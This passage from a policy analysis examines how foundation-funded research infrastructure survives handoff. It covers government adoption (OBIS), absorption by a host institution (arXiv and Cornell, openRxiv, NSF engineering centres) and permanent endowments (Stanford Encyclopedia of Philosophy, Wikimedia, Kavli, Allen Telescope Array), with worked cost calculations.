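OBIS survived 2014 and grew. By October 2025 its secretariat had 11 staff, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *IODE Steering Group for OBIS (SG-OBIS), Thirteenth Session* (2025). Only the manager held a permanent UNESCO post. Two others had project appointments, seven were consultants and one was a part-time administrator.

EU research projects paid for seven of the 11 positions, wholly or in part, including the data manager, who looks after the system that every user depends on. The Flemish government paid for the administrator, and a Flemish trust fund at UNESCO covered one of the consultants. The community engagement position was funded by project money, IODE's regular funds and a special account for OBIS.

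At the Assembly's request, the commission created a second permanent post, for a technical and scientific coordinator, and advertised it on 25 January 2024. The recruitment produced a candidate, but UNESCO's Director-General decided not to appoint them. UNESCO then stopped advertising jobs until a new Director-General took office after November 2025. The commission found temporary money to pay the data manager until the end of 2025, and the 2026 salary had to come from OBIS's projects.

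The governments that own the commission created a post for OBIS but couldn't get it filled. A shortage of funds doesn't fully explain this, since the post was in the regular programme. In June 2025 the Assembly complained that the commission's inability to fill established posts was slowing its work, and urged the Director-General to let the commission's executive secretary choose staff.

UNESCO advertised what appears to be the same post again in early 2026. *Programme Specialist (IODE/OBIS)* (2026) offered a renewable two-year contract with a starting salary of about $107,430 and a closing date of 16 March. After the 2024 advertisement, UNESCO chose a candidate but did not appoint them, so a new advertisement is only modest evidence that the problem is solved. UNESCO was still seeking outside help in a notice for an *OBIS Data Expert* (2026) dated 29 April.

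### Two agreements ending on the same day

OBIS also depends on its office in Ostend. The commission has an agreement with the Flanders Marine Institute, which houses the office with the support of the Flemish government. They first signed it in 2005 and renewed it in 2012, 2017 and 2022. The current version expires on 31 December 2026.

De Bruin and Rickards (2025), in *Performance Review of the IOC Project Office for IODE 2024*, judged it critical that Flemish funding continue at the same level. They described OBIS's operation as stable and its work as high quality. They also found the office overstretched, with too few permanent staff, and warned that its reliance on short-term consultants was unsustainable. Their evidence came largely from staff, partners and data centres, who would mostly want the office to stay open, so the praise is less informative than the criticism, although people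 seeking funding also have reason to stress understaffing.

In June 2025 the Assembly decided to continue the office and renew the agreement, provided Flanders agreed to keep hosting it. The outcome was still open at the start of 2026. In *OBIS*, a report for a meeting in late January, Tattersall and Lear (2026) asked IODE's managers for an update on the renewal. They co-chair the OBIS steering group, so they would very probably have known if Flanders had already signed.

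The United States, which had rejoined UNESCO in 2023, announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. Its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, the day the Flemish agreement expires. Losing American dues would strain UNESCO's regular budget, which pays for the OBIS manager and is meant to pay for the coordinator. Without the Flemish agreement, OBIS would also lose its office and administrator. Neither loss would directly stop the EU projects, but those end on their own schedules.

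The steering group has started to look for other donors. One proposal in October 2025 was to find several that would each give €20,000 to €40,000 a year for three years. Roughly three to five such donors would match the starting salary of the vacant post. The Minderoo Foundation, a private philanthropy, is paying a larger sum for a project from 2026 to 2028 in which local teams at 25 marine sites will sample DNA from seawater. This makes a foundation one of OBIS's main backers again, sixteen years after governments adopted it.

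### Did the takeover work?

There is a good case that OBIS did well after the takeover. It held 18.5 million records in April 2009 and 33 million by late 2012. *OBIS Infrastructure, Lessons Learned, and Vision for the Future* (2019) put the total at over 50 million, with more than 100 scientific papers a year referring to the database. Tattersall and Lear report 40 million new observations in about ten months and 169 peer-reviewed papers citing OBIS in 2025. The secretariat is also much larger than the one Sloan paid for, whose 2009 budget covered a senior officer, $200,000 of scientific and technical staff, and a half-time administrator.

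The public mandate probably helped OBIS attract this money, even though little of it came from UNESCO's regular budget. OBIS's *Governance* lists its place in the strategies of the commission and UNESCO, and its recognition by the UN General Assembly. That standing gives a ministry or an EU consortium a reason to include OBIS in its plans. When Rutgers withdrew, OBIS could move to the office in Ostend that Flanders was already hosting for IODE.

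But the growth figures can't show that the basic work is secure. Project funders pay for new things, such as DNA methods and maps of where species may live as the climate changes, and a database can add these while maintenance of its core system depends on the next grant. In October 2025 the steering group asked for regular reports on the projects to make sure they matched the OBIS work plan, presumably because it saw some risk that they might not. Staff who must keep winning projects also have less time to check records and help the regional centres.

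It also isn't clear how much of the growth to credit to the takeover. The regional centres funded themselves before and after it, and under the minimal plan their records could still have reached the public through the Global Biodiversity Information Facility. The commission's most plausible contribution was saving the central team and the coordination it provides. The outcome could satisfy a foundation that only wanted OBIS to survive, but one that wanted governments to take over the operating cost got much less than the 2009 vote seemed to promise.

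### The three cases on the four tests

| Test | Rubin Observatory | CGIAR centres after 1971 | OBIS in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mandate | Met: two US agencies approved it | Partly met: donors formed an informal group | Met: the Assembly adopted it in 2009 |
| Recurring budget line | Met, subject to yearly votes in Congress | Partly met: donors renewed their pledges each year | Partly met: mainly the manager's post |
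| Permanent posts | Partly met: operating bodies employ the staff under renewable agreements | Partly met: the centres had continuing staff, but pledges paid for them | Partly met: one filled and one vacant |
| Authority to fill posts | Met: the operating bodies hire | Met: each centre hired its own staff | Not met: UNESCO's Director-General could block appointments |

CGIAR had a weaker formal mandate than OBIS, yet its centres had far more money and have lasted for more than half a century. Two differences probably explain much of this. Governments could see larger harvests from the centres' work, which made the yearly pledge easier to defend at home, and the centres could appoint scientists without asking the donors. Having many donors also spread the risk, although the centres were still exposed if a large one withdrew.

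Three cases are too few to show which test matters most, and Rubin and CGIAR are famous partly because they succeeded. But the cases suggest that a foundation shouldn't stop negotiating once there is a mandate. OBIS got its mandate 14 months after the first offer, but more than 16 years later its data manager was still waiting for a secure salary.

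## Absorption by a host institution

By the time a foundation leaves, the staff it has been paying usually work for a host institution already. The least disruptive handoff is for that host to keep employing them from its own budget. The project doesn't need a new legal body or a vote by member states, and the people who know it best keep their jobs. But even an institution that has hosted a project for years may be unable to pay for it, as Rutgers was with OBIS.

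### What a host gives and takes

A host institution, such as a university, puts the project's staff on its own payroll and gives them offices and computing. A project that isn't a legal entity can't employ anyone, sign a lease or receive a grant, so the host does these things on its behalf. If the project ends the year with a deficit, the host can cover it from reserves or from a dean's budget.

In return, the host gets control of the project. Its pay scales limit what the project can offer an engineer, its personnel office affects how quickly vacancies are filled, and its management decides how the project ranks against teaching, buildings and other priorities.

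A host can administer a small project for much less than the project would spend on its own office. In its 2018 budget for arXiv, Cornell valued its administrative help at 26% of the server's direct costs and its buildings at another 11%. If an independent non-profit needed $300,000 a year for an accountant, an auditor, insurance, legal advice and part of a director's time, independence would add 75% to the costs of a project with direct costs of $400,000. The same help from a host, at Cornell's 26% rate, would come to $104,000. For a project with direct costs of $5 million, a separate office would add only 6%, while a host would provide $1.3 million of help for free. The two options cost the same when direct costs are about $1.15 million.

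The real break-even point is probably higher, since a separate office would grow with the project and a flat percentage may overstate what a large project costs its host. Still, as a project grows, both it and its host have less reason to stay together. A 5% deficit is $20,000 for the small project and $250,000 for the large one, and a dean is much less likely to have $250,000 to spare.

### arXiv's 25 years at Cornell

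The physicist Paul Ginsparg set up arXiv in 1991 at Los Alamos National Laboratory to automate an email list on which string theorists exchanged unpublished papers. He took it with him when he became a professor at Cornell in 2001. According to Physics Today (2026), the university library housed it until 2019, when it moved to the College of Computing and Information Science and then, within the year, to Cornell Tech, the university's applied science campus in New York City.

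The Simons Foundation, which supports mathematics and basic science, has funded arXiv since 2011. In 2013 arXiv received $771,000 in cash, of which Simons gave $350,000, member institutions $346,000 and the Cornell library $75,000. Most of the Simons money matched membership fees, so a library's payment could bring in an equal amount from the foundation. Members pledged $1,000 to $4,400 a year for five years at a time, and Cornell aimed to raise $504,000 a year from about 220 of them.

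These arrangements suited a small operation. In 2018 arXiv cost about $1.8 million, including some $420,000 of help in kind from Cornell. More than 160 volunteer moderators checked submissions, and nobody put a price on their time. But monthly submissions, which had been around 3,000 in 2001, passed 30,000 in March 2026, and the old software needed replacing. Costs doubled in two years:

| | Year to June 2023 | Year to June 2025 |
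|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $3.36 million | $6.71 million |
| Of which staff | $2.02 million | $3.52 million |
| Gifts and member contributions | $1.27 million | $1.66 million |
| Sponsored funding (mainly grants) | $0.53 million | $3.67 million |
| Cornell's help in kind | $0.89 million | $0.82 million |
| Other income | – | $0.25 million |
| Deficit | $0.67 million | $0.30 million |

Grants, many of them for specific projects, paid for most of the growth. Simons helped start a move to cloud computing in 2023. In November 2025, NASA and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences gave another $7 million. Schmidt's money was for finishing that move, and NASA's was for Cornell computer scientists to build and test tools for finding papers (Price, 2025). Neither was for the everyday work of receiving and checking submissions.

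Cornell Tech covered arXiv's fiscal 2025 deficit of $297,000, about 4% of costs. Including in-kind support, Cornell was contributing $1.1 million, or about 17%. The budget for the following year, arXiv's last at Cornell, had costs of $8.8 million, a deficit of about $465,000 and $1.9 million of in-kind support. Cornell's contribution would have more than doubled, to about $2.35 million. Much of this is an accounting value for offices and services that the university might have kept anyway, but the deficit had to be covered in cash while Cornell was facing federal funding cuts. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, told Physics Today that his campus would no longer have the funds to cover the deficit.

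### What 270 members could pay

arXiv had some 270 paying members, which raises the question of why their fees couldn't replace Cornell's support. As arXiv's *Membership* explains, the standard fee depends on how many papers an institution's researchers submit. The top 100 institutions pay $5,000 a year, the next 400 pay $2,500 and all others $1,000. An institution that mainly reads papers, or has little money, can choose to pay less than $1,000. One that wants to give more can become a "Champion" for $10,000 or above.

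| If 270 members paid | Total | Share of 2025 costs |
|---|---|---|
| The standard fee, assuming they are the 270 heaviest submitters | $925,000 | 14% |
| $5,000 each | $1.35 million | 20% |
| $10,000 each | $2.7 million | 40% |

Even if every member paid the Champion rate, someone else would still have to pay 60% of the cost. Each member would have to pay almost $25,000 to cover all of it.

There is little to persuade them to do that. Members get public recognition, statistics on their own submissions and the chance to serve on an advisory body, while everyone else can read and post papers for free. This is the free-rider problem again. Gifts and member contributions still rose by 31% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, but their share of costs fell from 38% to 25%. (arXiv's *Submission Data FAQ* puts membership at about 30% of the budget, a figure that probably dates from before the costs doubled.)

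Companies could make a larger difference. arXiv's *Funding Support* suggests that corporate sponsors give between $10,000 and $200,000 a year, in cash or in kind. Fourteen sponsors giving $200,000 each would bring in more than all 270 members would at the Champion rate. Computer science, and AI in particular, is the fastest-growing part of arXiv, so some rich companies have a reason to pay. But a server that depended on them would have to show that its moderation was independent of them.

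### Independence on 1 July 2026

On 1 July 2026 arXiv completed a spin-out, leaving its host institution, Cornell, to become a separate non-profit company, arXiv, Inc. Morrisett told Jones (2026) that the idea had been around for more than a decade, so the deficit probably affected the timing more than the decision. He argued that universities aren't set up to run software services. They also aren't used to paying what good software engineers cost, and Cornell Tech had to "pull strings" to hire the ones it had. The new organisation advertised a salary of $300,000 for its chief executive.

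Cornell's name was apparently also an obstacle to fundraising. Morrisett said donors in Europe and Asia were less comfortable sending money to an American university and hoping it would reach arXiv. He also told Fleischman, who covered the plan for Cornell's own newspaper, that he wanted support that would last "well beyond a particular dean valuing it". Coming from a Cornell dean, the remark implies that 25 years at Cornell had not made arXiv a settled responsibility of the university.

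Little changed for users or staff on the day of the handoff. The new body offered jobs to 26 employees and kept its offices at Cornell Tech. It had no permanent chief executive for its first weeks. On 30 July, arXiv announced that Penelope Lewis would fill the post (announcement reproduced in Price, 2026), and she started on 17 August.

Control changed less than one might expect from the word "independent". The Simons Foundation and Cornell are the company's founding members, a legal role separate from the fee-paying membership. According to arXiv's *Board of Directors*, each appoints four directors, and the full board may add up to four more. Of the first eight, three work for Cornell and two for Simons, and those five include the chair, the treasurer and the secretary. The founding members give up their powers by 31 July 2031, when the board takes over entirely. Libraries that pay fees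 can advise through a council but have no right to board seats.

By May 2026, arXiv had raised enough to cover its expected needs for three years, until about mid-2029. Ivan Oransky, who advises the Simons Foundation and now chairs the arXiv board, told Physics Today that Simons had committed to support arXiv for at least five years and that two other foundations, which he didn't name, had also made long-term commitments. The Simons commitment could end at roughly the same time as the foundation's right to appoint directors. If Simons left then, arXiv would lose a major funder just as its board became fully responsible for raising money.

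arXiv also no longer has its host's financial backing. At the end of 2018 it held operating reserves of $300,000, almost exactly the size of the 2025 deficit. A stand-alone organisation with reserves of that size could survive one year with such a deficit.

### A similar move in biology

The biology server bioRxiv and the medical server medRxiv had left their host a year earlier. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, started bioRxiv in 2013, and medRxiv followed in 2019 with the publisher BMJ and Yale University as partners. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has supported bioRxiv since 2017 and later began supporting medRxiv, according to Biohub's *Introducing openRxiv*.

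In March 2025 a new non-profit, openRxiv, took over bioRxiv and medRxiv. According to the launch statement in infoDOCKET's *openRxiv Launch to Sustain and Expand Preprint Sharing* (2025), independence would make it easier for the servers to grow and adapt. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative gave $16 million towards openRxiv, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Slashdot's *Preprint Sites bioRxiv and medRxiv Launch New Era of Independence*. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, BMJ and Yale remained supporters.

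In both moves, the host handed over the project while the main foundation stayed. This is discouraging for a foundation that hopes to leave. Although the servers were famous and heavily used, neither of the two respected institutions that had housed them for years took over the whole operating cost. As the servers grew, the foundations became more involved. The two new bodies differ mainly in how widely they have spread the risk. arXiv has members, several foundations and some corporate sponsors, whereas openRxiv initially got most of its money from one philanthropy.

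However, two preprint servers aren't a fair sample of hosted projects. They are unusually large, and almost all of their users work elsewhere. A host has more reason to keep a project that its own professors and students use every day.

### Engineering centres after NSF

NSF's Engineering Research Centers are a better test of that. In each one, several university departments work with companies on a technology such as medical robotics or electronic packaging. NSF pays for about ten years and expects the centres to support themselves afterwards, so many universities have had to decide what to keep.

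Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the directors of all 33 centres whose support had ended. Twenty-six directors (79%) answered a short questionnaire, and 14 of the 19 who received a longer one also completed it. Williams and Lewis found that 27 of the 33 centres (82%) were still running. The figure often appears as 83%, for example in the ERC Association's *NSF Program Management*, which describes those centres as self-sustaining.

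To count as "self-sustaining", a centre only had to still exist on campus as a functioning unit with some of the features of an Engineering Research Center. It didn't have to match its old budget or do without public money, and many centres relied on other federal grants. Two of the 27 self-sustaining centres had only one or two professors left. Twenty-three centres, or 70% of the original 33, met a stricter test of whether they still combined research, teaching and work with industry across disciplines and involved both undergraduates and graduate students.

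The sample also leaves out centres that failed early. Of the 54 centres NSF had funded by 2009, 15 were still receiving support and 33 had completed their term. The other six presumably lost their funding at a review. Counting them as closures lowers the survival rate from 82% to 69%.

More than 80% of the centres had less money than before. The median budget of the survivors was about $2 million a year, whereas NSF alone had typically given between $1.4 million and $4 million. (The mean was $6 million, because one centre had grown to $50 million.) Among those that answered, 70% had fewer undergraduates taking part, 62% had fewer professors and 57% had fewer graduate students. Most no longer had an education director. Two-thirds had planned to give up their work with schools and their summer research places for undergraduates.

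What the centres cut matters more for infrastructure than how many of them survived. They had used NSF's money for things other funders wouldn't support, including long-term basic research, technicians, equipment maintenance and administrative staff, and these were the most vulnerable when it ended. Companies valued the basic research but generally wouldn't pay for it, and most centres moved towards shorter, more applied projects. The costs of a shared database or instrument are almost entirely of the kind that these centres found hardest to cover. Centres could still count as survivors after losing their technicians, but a database gradually becomes less useful without curators, even if it stays online.

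Most continuing centres received between $50,000 and $1 million a year from their university. Some of this support was cash, and the rest was equipment, space, administrative help, tuition waivers or a share of the overhead the university collected on the centre's grants.

Universities were more eager to take over teaching. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* describes how an electronics packaging centre at Georgia Tech developed two courses, paid for them for about two years, and then asked the engineering departments to make them permanent. Approval took a little over a year and came before the NSF money ended, so the courses no longer needed much support from the centre. At a centre for sensing and imaging, the dean's office took over the education director's salary, and the programmes spread to the whole college.

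Six centres had disbanded. Their directors blamed a lack of money, a fall in the semiconductor industry's support for university research, and decisions by their host universities. Some universities wanted fewer centres, and one broke a promise to share royalties from spin-off companies with its centre. All six came from the first four groups that NSF funded, so they had had more years in which to fail. The earliest centres had also spent much of their last period applying for a second NSF award instead of looking for other money.

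These results don't apply directly to a foundation's database. The centres knew from the start that their NSF funding would end after ten or eleven years, and most collected fees from companies throughout. NSF reduced its payments over the last two years and, from the mid-1990s, asked for a business plan in the sixth year. More than a third of the centres still put off planning until the last two or three years, and three-quarters thought NSF had been too optimistic about self-sufficiency. A project whose users pay nothing and that has only a year's warning would probably do worse.

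### Data science at three universities

The Moore–Sloan Data Science Environments show what universities may keep when foundations fund people rather than equipment. In 2013, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the Sloan Foundation committed $37.8 million over five years to New York University, the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley. The foundations wanted to create careers for researchers who write software and analyse data, because universities tended to reward only published papers.

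All three universities still had data science organisations after the grant ended. New York University kept its Center for Data Science, which has its own professors and degrees. Washington kept its eScience Institute. Berkeley went furthest, opening a College of Computing, Data Science, and Society in 2023 while keeping the institute that the grant had funded.

The foundations deserve only part of the credit for this. The New York centre and the Washington institute existed before the grant, and rising student demand for data science gave the universities their own reasons to expand. Still, what they kept fits the experience of the engineering centres. Degrees and professorships bring in students and tuition, and universities have regular budgets for both. None of the three universities had a regular budget for the links between them. The Academic Data Science Alliance, a separate body,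 took on that work from 2019, with help from the same foundations.

### Why funders left the African Academy of Sciences

In 2015 the African Academy of Sciences in Nairobi and the African Union's development agency set up a platform to award and manage research grants on the continent. The British foundation Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the British government supported it. They wanted African institutions to run programmes that funders had managed from London or Seattle. The largest programme, DELTAS Africa, trained researchers through a network of African universities and institutes.

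In 2021 the funders decided to move their programmes out of the academy, apparently mainly because of concern about its governance after a period of internal conflict. The programmes and much of the team moved to the Science for Africa Foundation, a new non-profit in the same city. The academy continued as a body of elected fellows.

This was a failure of hosting, and the academy had never really absorbed the programmes. It employed the staff and signed the contracts, but nearly all of the money came from the funders, who could therefore take it elsewhere. At Berkeley, by contrast, the university had put its own posts and budget into data science, and no foundation could have moved them. Funders give up the power to intervene in this way when a host takes over. The African case suggests that they should keep it until the host has shown that it can manage the project, although a host finds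 it harder to plan or invest when funders can remove a programme at will.

### When a host keeps paying

A host is most likely to keep paying for something that its own people use, and its own reason to pay weakens as the resource serves more of the field. A university that considered only its own interest would cover the full $1 million annual cost of the hypothetical database only if its researchers got at least a quarter of the $4 million in value to users. Few shared resources provide that much of their value to one institution. Cornell was bearing about 17% of arXiv's costs in 2025, though Cornell researchers surely wrote a far smaller share of the papers. Ginsparg told Physics Today that running a worldwide exchange on this scale isn't central to a university's mission.

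Reputation can make up some of the difference while the project's cost is small. A dean who likes a project can probably find $50,000 in most years, which was the lower end of what universities gave the engineering centres. A project that needs $1 million competes openly with professors' posts for funding. A foundation planning for absorption should therefore estimate the cost five or ten years ahead, because success could raise it beyond what the host will pay.

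The support also has to outlast the person who arranged it. Georgia Tech's courses were safer than the payments covering arXiv's deficit because departments had formally approved the courses, while the payments depended on a dean's budget. A database would have similar protection if the university put a permanent post for its curator in its regular budget before the last grant payment. A letter promising "continued commitment" offers much less protection, as the centre that lost its royalties found.

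Outside income still helps, because a host finds it easier to pay part of a cost than the whole. None of the surviving engineering centres seems to have relied on its university's money alone. But the host has to account for outside income well enough that donors trust the host with it. Cornell and the African academy both had difficulty with this, in very different ways.

A foundation can also prepare for the host to change its mind. The grant agreement could specify who owns the project's name, data and web address, and let the project take them to a new host along with any unspent money. Cornell cooperated when arXiv left and helped set up its successor. A university that was closing a database against its users' wishes might be less helpful, and without such a clause the staff might have to rebuild the resource under another name.

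## Permanent endowment

Cornell Tech could cover arXiv's deficit only while it had money to spare. An endowment removes that kind of dependence because the capital is already set aside and nobody has to approve the payments each year. An endowment wouldn't have filled the vacant post at OBIS, since UNESCO would still have had to appoint someone. It is also the most expensive way for a foundation to leave, because it has to be funded for every future year in advance.

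### The size of the fund

Let E be the endowment, C next year's operating cost, r the yearly return after investment fees, and g the yearly growth of costs. Both rates are real, meaning that they leave out general inflation. By the end of the year, the fund has grown to E(1 + r) and pays out C. Costs then rise by g, so what remains must also be larger than E by g if the fund is to be as safe as it was at the start:

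E(1 + r) − C = E(1 + g)

This rearranges to E = C / (r − g).

A fund that only has to last n years can spend its capital as well as its returns. With steady costs it needs C × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r, which is much less. For a resource that costs $5 million a year, the two approaches compare like this:

| Real return | Real growth of costs | Permanent fund | Fund for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | $125 million | $41 million |
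| 4% | 2% | $250 million | $44 million |
| 3% | 0% | $167 million | $43 million |
| 3% | 2% | $500 million | $46 million |

At a 4% return, cost growth of 2% a year adds only $3 million to the amount needed for the ten-year fund, but it doubles the amount needed for a permanent endowment. If costs grow as fast as returns, no endowment is large enough. Operating costs are likely to grow faster than inflation because they are mostly salaries, which tend to rise faster than prices over long periods.

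A 4% real return is plausible but not safe to assume. The Kresge Foundation's *2025 Financials* gives a return of 7.1% a year over the ten years to the end of 2025. American consumer prices rose by a little over 3% a year in that time, so the real return was almost 4%. But shares did well in that decade, and a small fund may not get the investment terms of a multibillion-dollar foundation.

### When the bad years come first

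A fund can average a 4% return and still run out of money if its losses come early. Suppose two funds each start with $125 million and pay out $5 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The first loses 3% a year for ten years and then gains 11.5% a year for ten. The second has the same two decades in reverse order. Both average 4% a year over the twenty years, but the first ends with $58 million and the second with $167 million. If both then earn a steady 4%, the first runs out in its 36th year.

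The order of returns matters because the fund keeps paying salaries while it shrinks. After its ten bad years, the first fund has $48 million, so the same $5 million is more than 10% of the capital. The money it has already spent can't grow in the good decade.

A spending rule limits what a fund may pay out each year. If the rule allows 4% of the current value instead of a fixed sum, the payments fall with the fund and can't exhaust it. In the same bad decade, though, the yearly payout would drop from $5 million to about $2.4 million, and the resource would probably have to cut half its staff.

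Many endowments therefore apply the percentage to an average of several years' values, a method finance officers call smoothing. If a fund is worth $100 million for two years and then drops to $70 million, a 4% payout based on the current value falls from $4 million to $2.8 million. With a three-year average, it falls to $3.6 million and reaches $2.8 million two years later if the market doesn't recover. This gives the staff time to adjust, but in the first year the fund pays out more than 5% of its reduced value.

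Stanford's trustees set a payout each year using a formula partly based on market conditions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Money matters*. After the 2008 crash, the university chose to cut its budget quickly. Stanford University (2014) argued that a long series of smaller cuts would have eroded morale, and that quick cuts helped the endowment recover sooner. A university can spread such cuts over many departments, which a database with two employees can't do.

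### The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a free online reference work that began in 1995. Philosophers write and review its entries without pay, and a small staff at Stanford edits them. Public grants funded the encyclopedia at first, but its principal editor, Edward Zalta, didn't want to depend on a new proposal every two years. He and the project's advisers ruled out subscriptions because they wanted the encyclopedia to stay free.

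According to Ithaka S+R (2015), they instead set out in 2003 to raise $4.125 million, based on estimated costs of $200,000 a year and an assumed annual payout of 4.8%. Academic libraries were to give $3 million, including a $500,000 match from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, and Stanford was to raise the rest. The target was tight from the start, because with a real return of 4%, even steady costs of $200,000 a year would have required $5 million.

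Library rules generally forbid donations but allow membership dues, so the project set up a membership association at Indiana University, whose dues go into the endowment. A library pays once, and the amount depends on the highest philosophy degree its university awards. The original rates were $15,000 for universities with a doctoral programme, $6,000 for those with a master's and $3,000 for those with only a bachelor's degree. Dues have since risen by 5%, and Indiana University Libraries' *SEPIA* lists rates as low as $315 for libraries in Africa.

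The federal match ruled out selective benefits with any monetary value. Members got a banner thanking their library and an easy way to download the archives, which they may publish only if the encyclopedia closes. They were probably reassured more by the contract, which lets Stanford spend the dues only on the encyclopedia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Letter to Librarians* sets out the other terms. The money moves with the project if another institution takes it over, and if the project ends, Stanford returns the dues to the libraries with any unspent interest and appreciation.

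Some librarians objected to paying for something that anyone could read for free, but nearly 600 institutions had paid by the end of 2008. The endowment had reached about $3.3 million by early 2009. It was due to pay at least $160,000, or 75% of a budget of $214,050, and Stanford made up the difference.

Progress stopped after the 2008 crash. Stanford's endowment, which includes the encyclopedia's money, lost 20 to 30% of its value in the second half of that year. In 2010 the editors reported in NISO's *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Experience* that few libraries had joined since. The shortfall had grown from $700,000 to $1 million because the full sum hadn't arrived on time. The editors had started selling individual memberships for $5 to $25 a year, which gave readers nicely formatted copies of the entries and raised 5 to 10% of the budget.

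By 2015 the library endowment paid only around a third of the budget, according to Quartz's *This free online encyclopedia has achieved what Wikipedia can only dream of*. Stanford paid 60%. Some of the fall in the endowment's share from 75% may be due to accounting, since the 2009 budget left out hosting and the later one may have included the five Stanford employees who spent a fifth of their time on technical support. But the university had clearly not been able to withdraw. In July 2026 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still named three Stanford offices among those supporting its operations.

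The encyclopedia has stayed free for three decades, and Zalta told Quartz that it no longer needed to apply for grants. It relied on a partial endowment and continued funding from its wealthy host.

### Wikimedia and the Kavli institutes

The Wikimedia Endowment, a permanent fund for Wikipedia and its sister projects, has far more capital but covers a much smaller share of its projects' costs. It became a separate charity in September 2023, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites. Grantable's *Wikimedia Endowment*, a summary of the fund's 2024 tax filing, lists assets of $144.3 million and a single grant of $2.6 million. That is a payout of 1.8%, so the fund presumably kept most of its returns in order to grow.

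The Wikimedia Foundation received $168.2 million in contributions in the year to June 2024, about 65 times the grant. Replacing those contributions permanently would take $4.2 billion, assuming a 4% real return and steady costs. For now, the endowment can only supplement the yearly appeals to readers.

The Kavli Foundation, set up by the businessman Fred Kavli, endows research institutes inside universities. Inside Philanthropy's *Kavli Foundation* lists twenty of them, with more than $450 million in total grants and endowments. The foundation started each institute with $7.5 million for the university's endowment, and yearly payouts have sometimes reached $2 million or more.

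Later arrangements required more from the universities. Stanford Linear Accelerator Center's *Kavli Grant Establishes Endowment to Support KIPAC* (2008) reports that Stanford offered matching money to bring the fund for its astrophysics institute up to $20 million. The Kavli Foundation later helped create $20 million endowments for brain research at Johns Hopkins, Rockefeller University and the University of California, San Francisco. For each endowment, the foundation and the university both contributed $10 million, which gave the university a reason to keep the institute open.

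An endowment of this size covers only a small part of what an institute costs. The Kavli institute in Trondheim, Norway, was to get about NOK 5 million a year from a gift of NOK 100 million, according to Nordic Life Science's *Kavli Institute given multimillion grant*. At the same 5% rate, $20 million would pay $1 million a year. The Kavli institute at Oxford was planned for more than 40 faculty members and 400 students and research staff, so that payout would come to less than $2,300 per person a year.

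| Endowment | Capital | Yearly payout | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Encyclopedia, 2009 | About $3.3 million | $160,000 | 75% |
| Wikimedia Endowment, 2024 | $144.3 million | $2.6 million | Roughly 1.5%, using contributions as a guide to costs |
| A newer Kavli institute | $20 million | About $1 million, at a 5% payout | A small part, judging by staff numbers |

The Kavli institutes can manage with this amount because universities already pay the professors and outside grants pay for much of the research. The endowment money can go to fellowships and to ideas that grant committees might reject. Usually no one else pays the staff of a shared database, so it would have to spend the same $1 million on curators and engineers first.

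The foundation hasn't ended its support completely either. According to UC San Diego, it endowed the institute there with $13.5 million in 2004 and later added $5 million to match other donors. But the later money went into an existing fund, and the institute didn't need it to stay open, whereas arXiv did need its next grant.

### A telescope without operating money

Donors who pay only for construction leave the operating cost to someone else. The Allen Telescope Array, a group of radio dishes in northern California, searches for signals from other civilisations and does ordinary radio astronomy. The plan was for 350 dishes, but only 42 were complete when the first phase ended in 2007. That phase cost $50 million, and Scientific American's *Budget crunch mothballs telescopes built to search for alien signals* reports that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave half.

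The SETI Institute, a non-profit, raised the construction money, and the University of California, Berkeley, was responsible for operations. This arrangement was reasonable, since Berkeley had run the observatory at Hat Creek, where the array stands, for about five decades. But Berkeley relied on grants from NSF and money from the state of California, and neither funder had promised to pay for as long as the dishes worked.

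SETI Institute's *Status of the Allen Telescope Array* (2011), an April letter to donors, reported that NSF's support for the observatory had dropped to about a tenth of its former level and that California was cutting its own budget. Berkeley therefore put the array, which had been open for less than four years, into "hibernation", with a much smaller staff keeping the equipment safe and no normal observations.

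Running the array cost $1.5 million a year, and the search for signals cost at least another $1 million. At a 4% real return and with steady costs, an endowment for the array alone would have required $37.5 million, three-quarters of the construction cost. Funding ten years of operations would have required only about $12 million. The donors could have set that aside by building a smaller first phase, which would have funded the array until about 2017.

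The SETI Institute had been trying for more than two years to find someone new to pay for the array. It wanted the US Air Force to use the array to track space debris, but federal budget problems delayed the money. In the summer of 2011 an online appeal raised a little over $200,000, enough to run the array for about seven weeks. The dishes began observing again in December with money from the Air Force and the donors, and the research institute SRI International took over the site from Berkeley the following year. The appeal brought attention and some extra time, but the array probably couldn't have continued without a customer that had its own use for it.

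### The dispute over perpetuity

Supporters of permanent endowments care most about independence. In Inside Philanthropy's *How a Leading Science Funder Embraces Uncertainty* (2020), Chris Martin, a director at the Kavli Foundation, called the foundation's approach an exercise in trust, because the university controls the payout and doesn't have to ask for it again. Researchers can then pursue work that a funder finds unfashionable. An endowment also lets a project offer its staff secure jobs.

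The encyclopedia has this independence only to the extent that its endowment covers its costs. Stanford invests the encyclopedia's money and has paid much of its budget, so the university presumably has more influence over the project than the size of the fund suggests.

Critics say a permanent endowment costs too much. The $125 million that would support one resource permanently could instead support three resources for ten years each, at $41 million apiece. Universities reply that spending capital now leaves less income for later, an argument Randy Livingston, Stanford's chief financial officer, made in Stanford Magazine's *Why You Can’t Just Use the Endowment for That*. The argument is good for a university, which expects to be teaching in 250 years, but much weaker for a database that may be obsolete in twenty.

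A time-limited endowment is a compromise in which the foundation hands over the full ten-year sum and the project controls it without further approval. arXiv's founding members and donors have done something similar on a smaller scale, with about three years of launch funding. But this only postpones the handoff, and the staff have to find a successor while the fund is running down. If they wait until the ninth year to start looking, they're no better off than with an ordinary grant.

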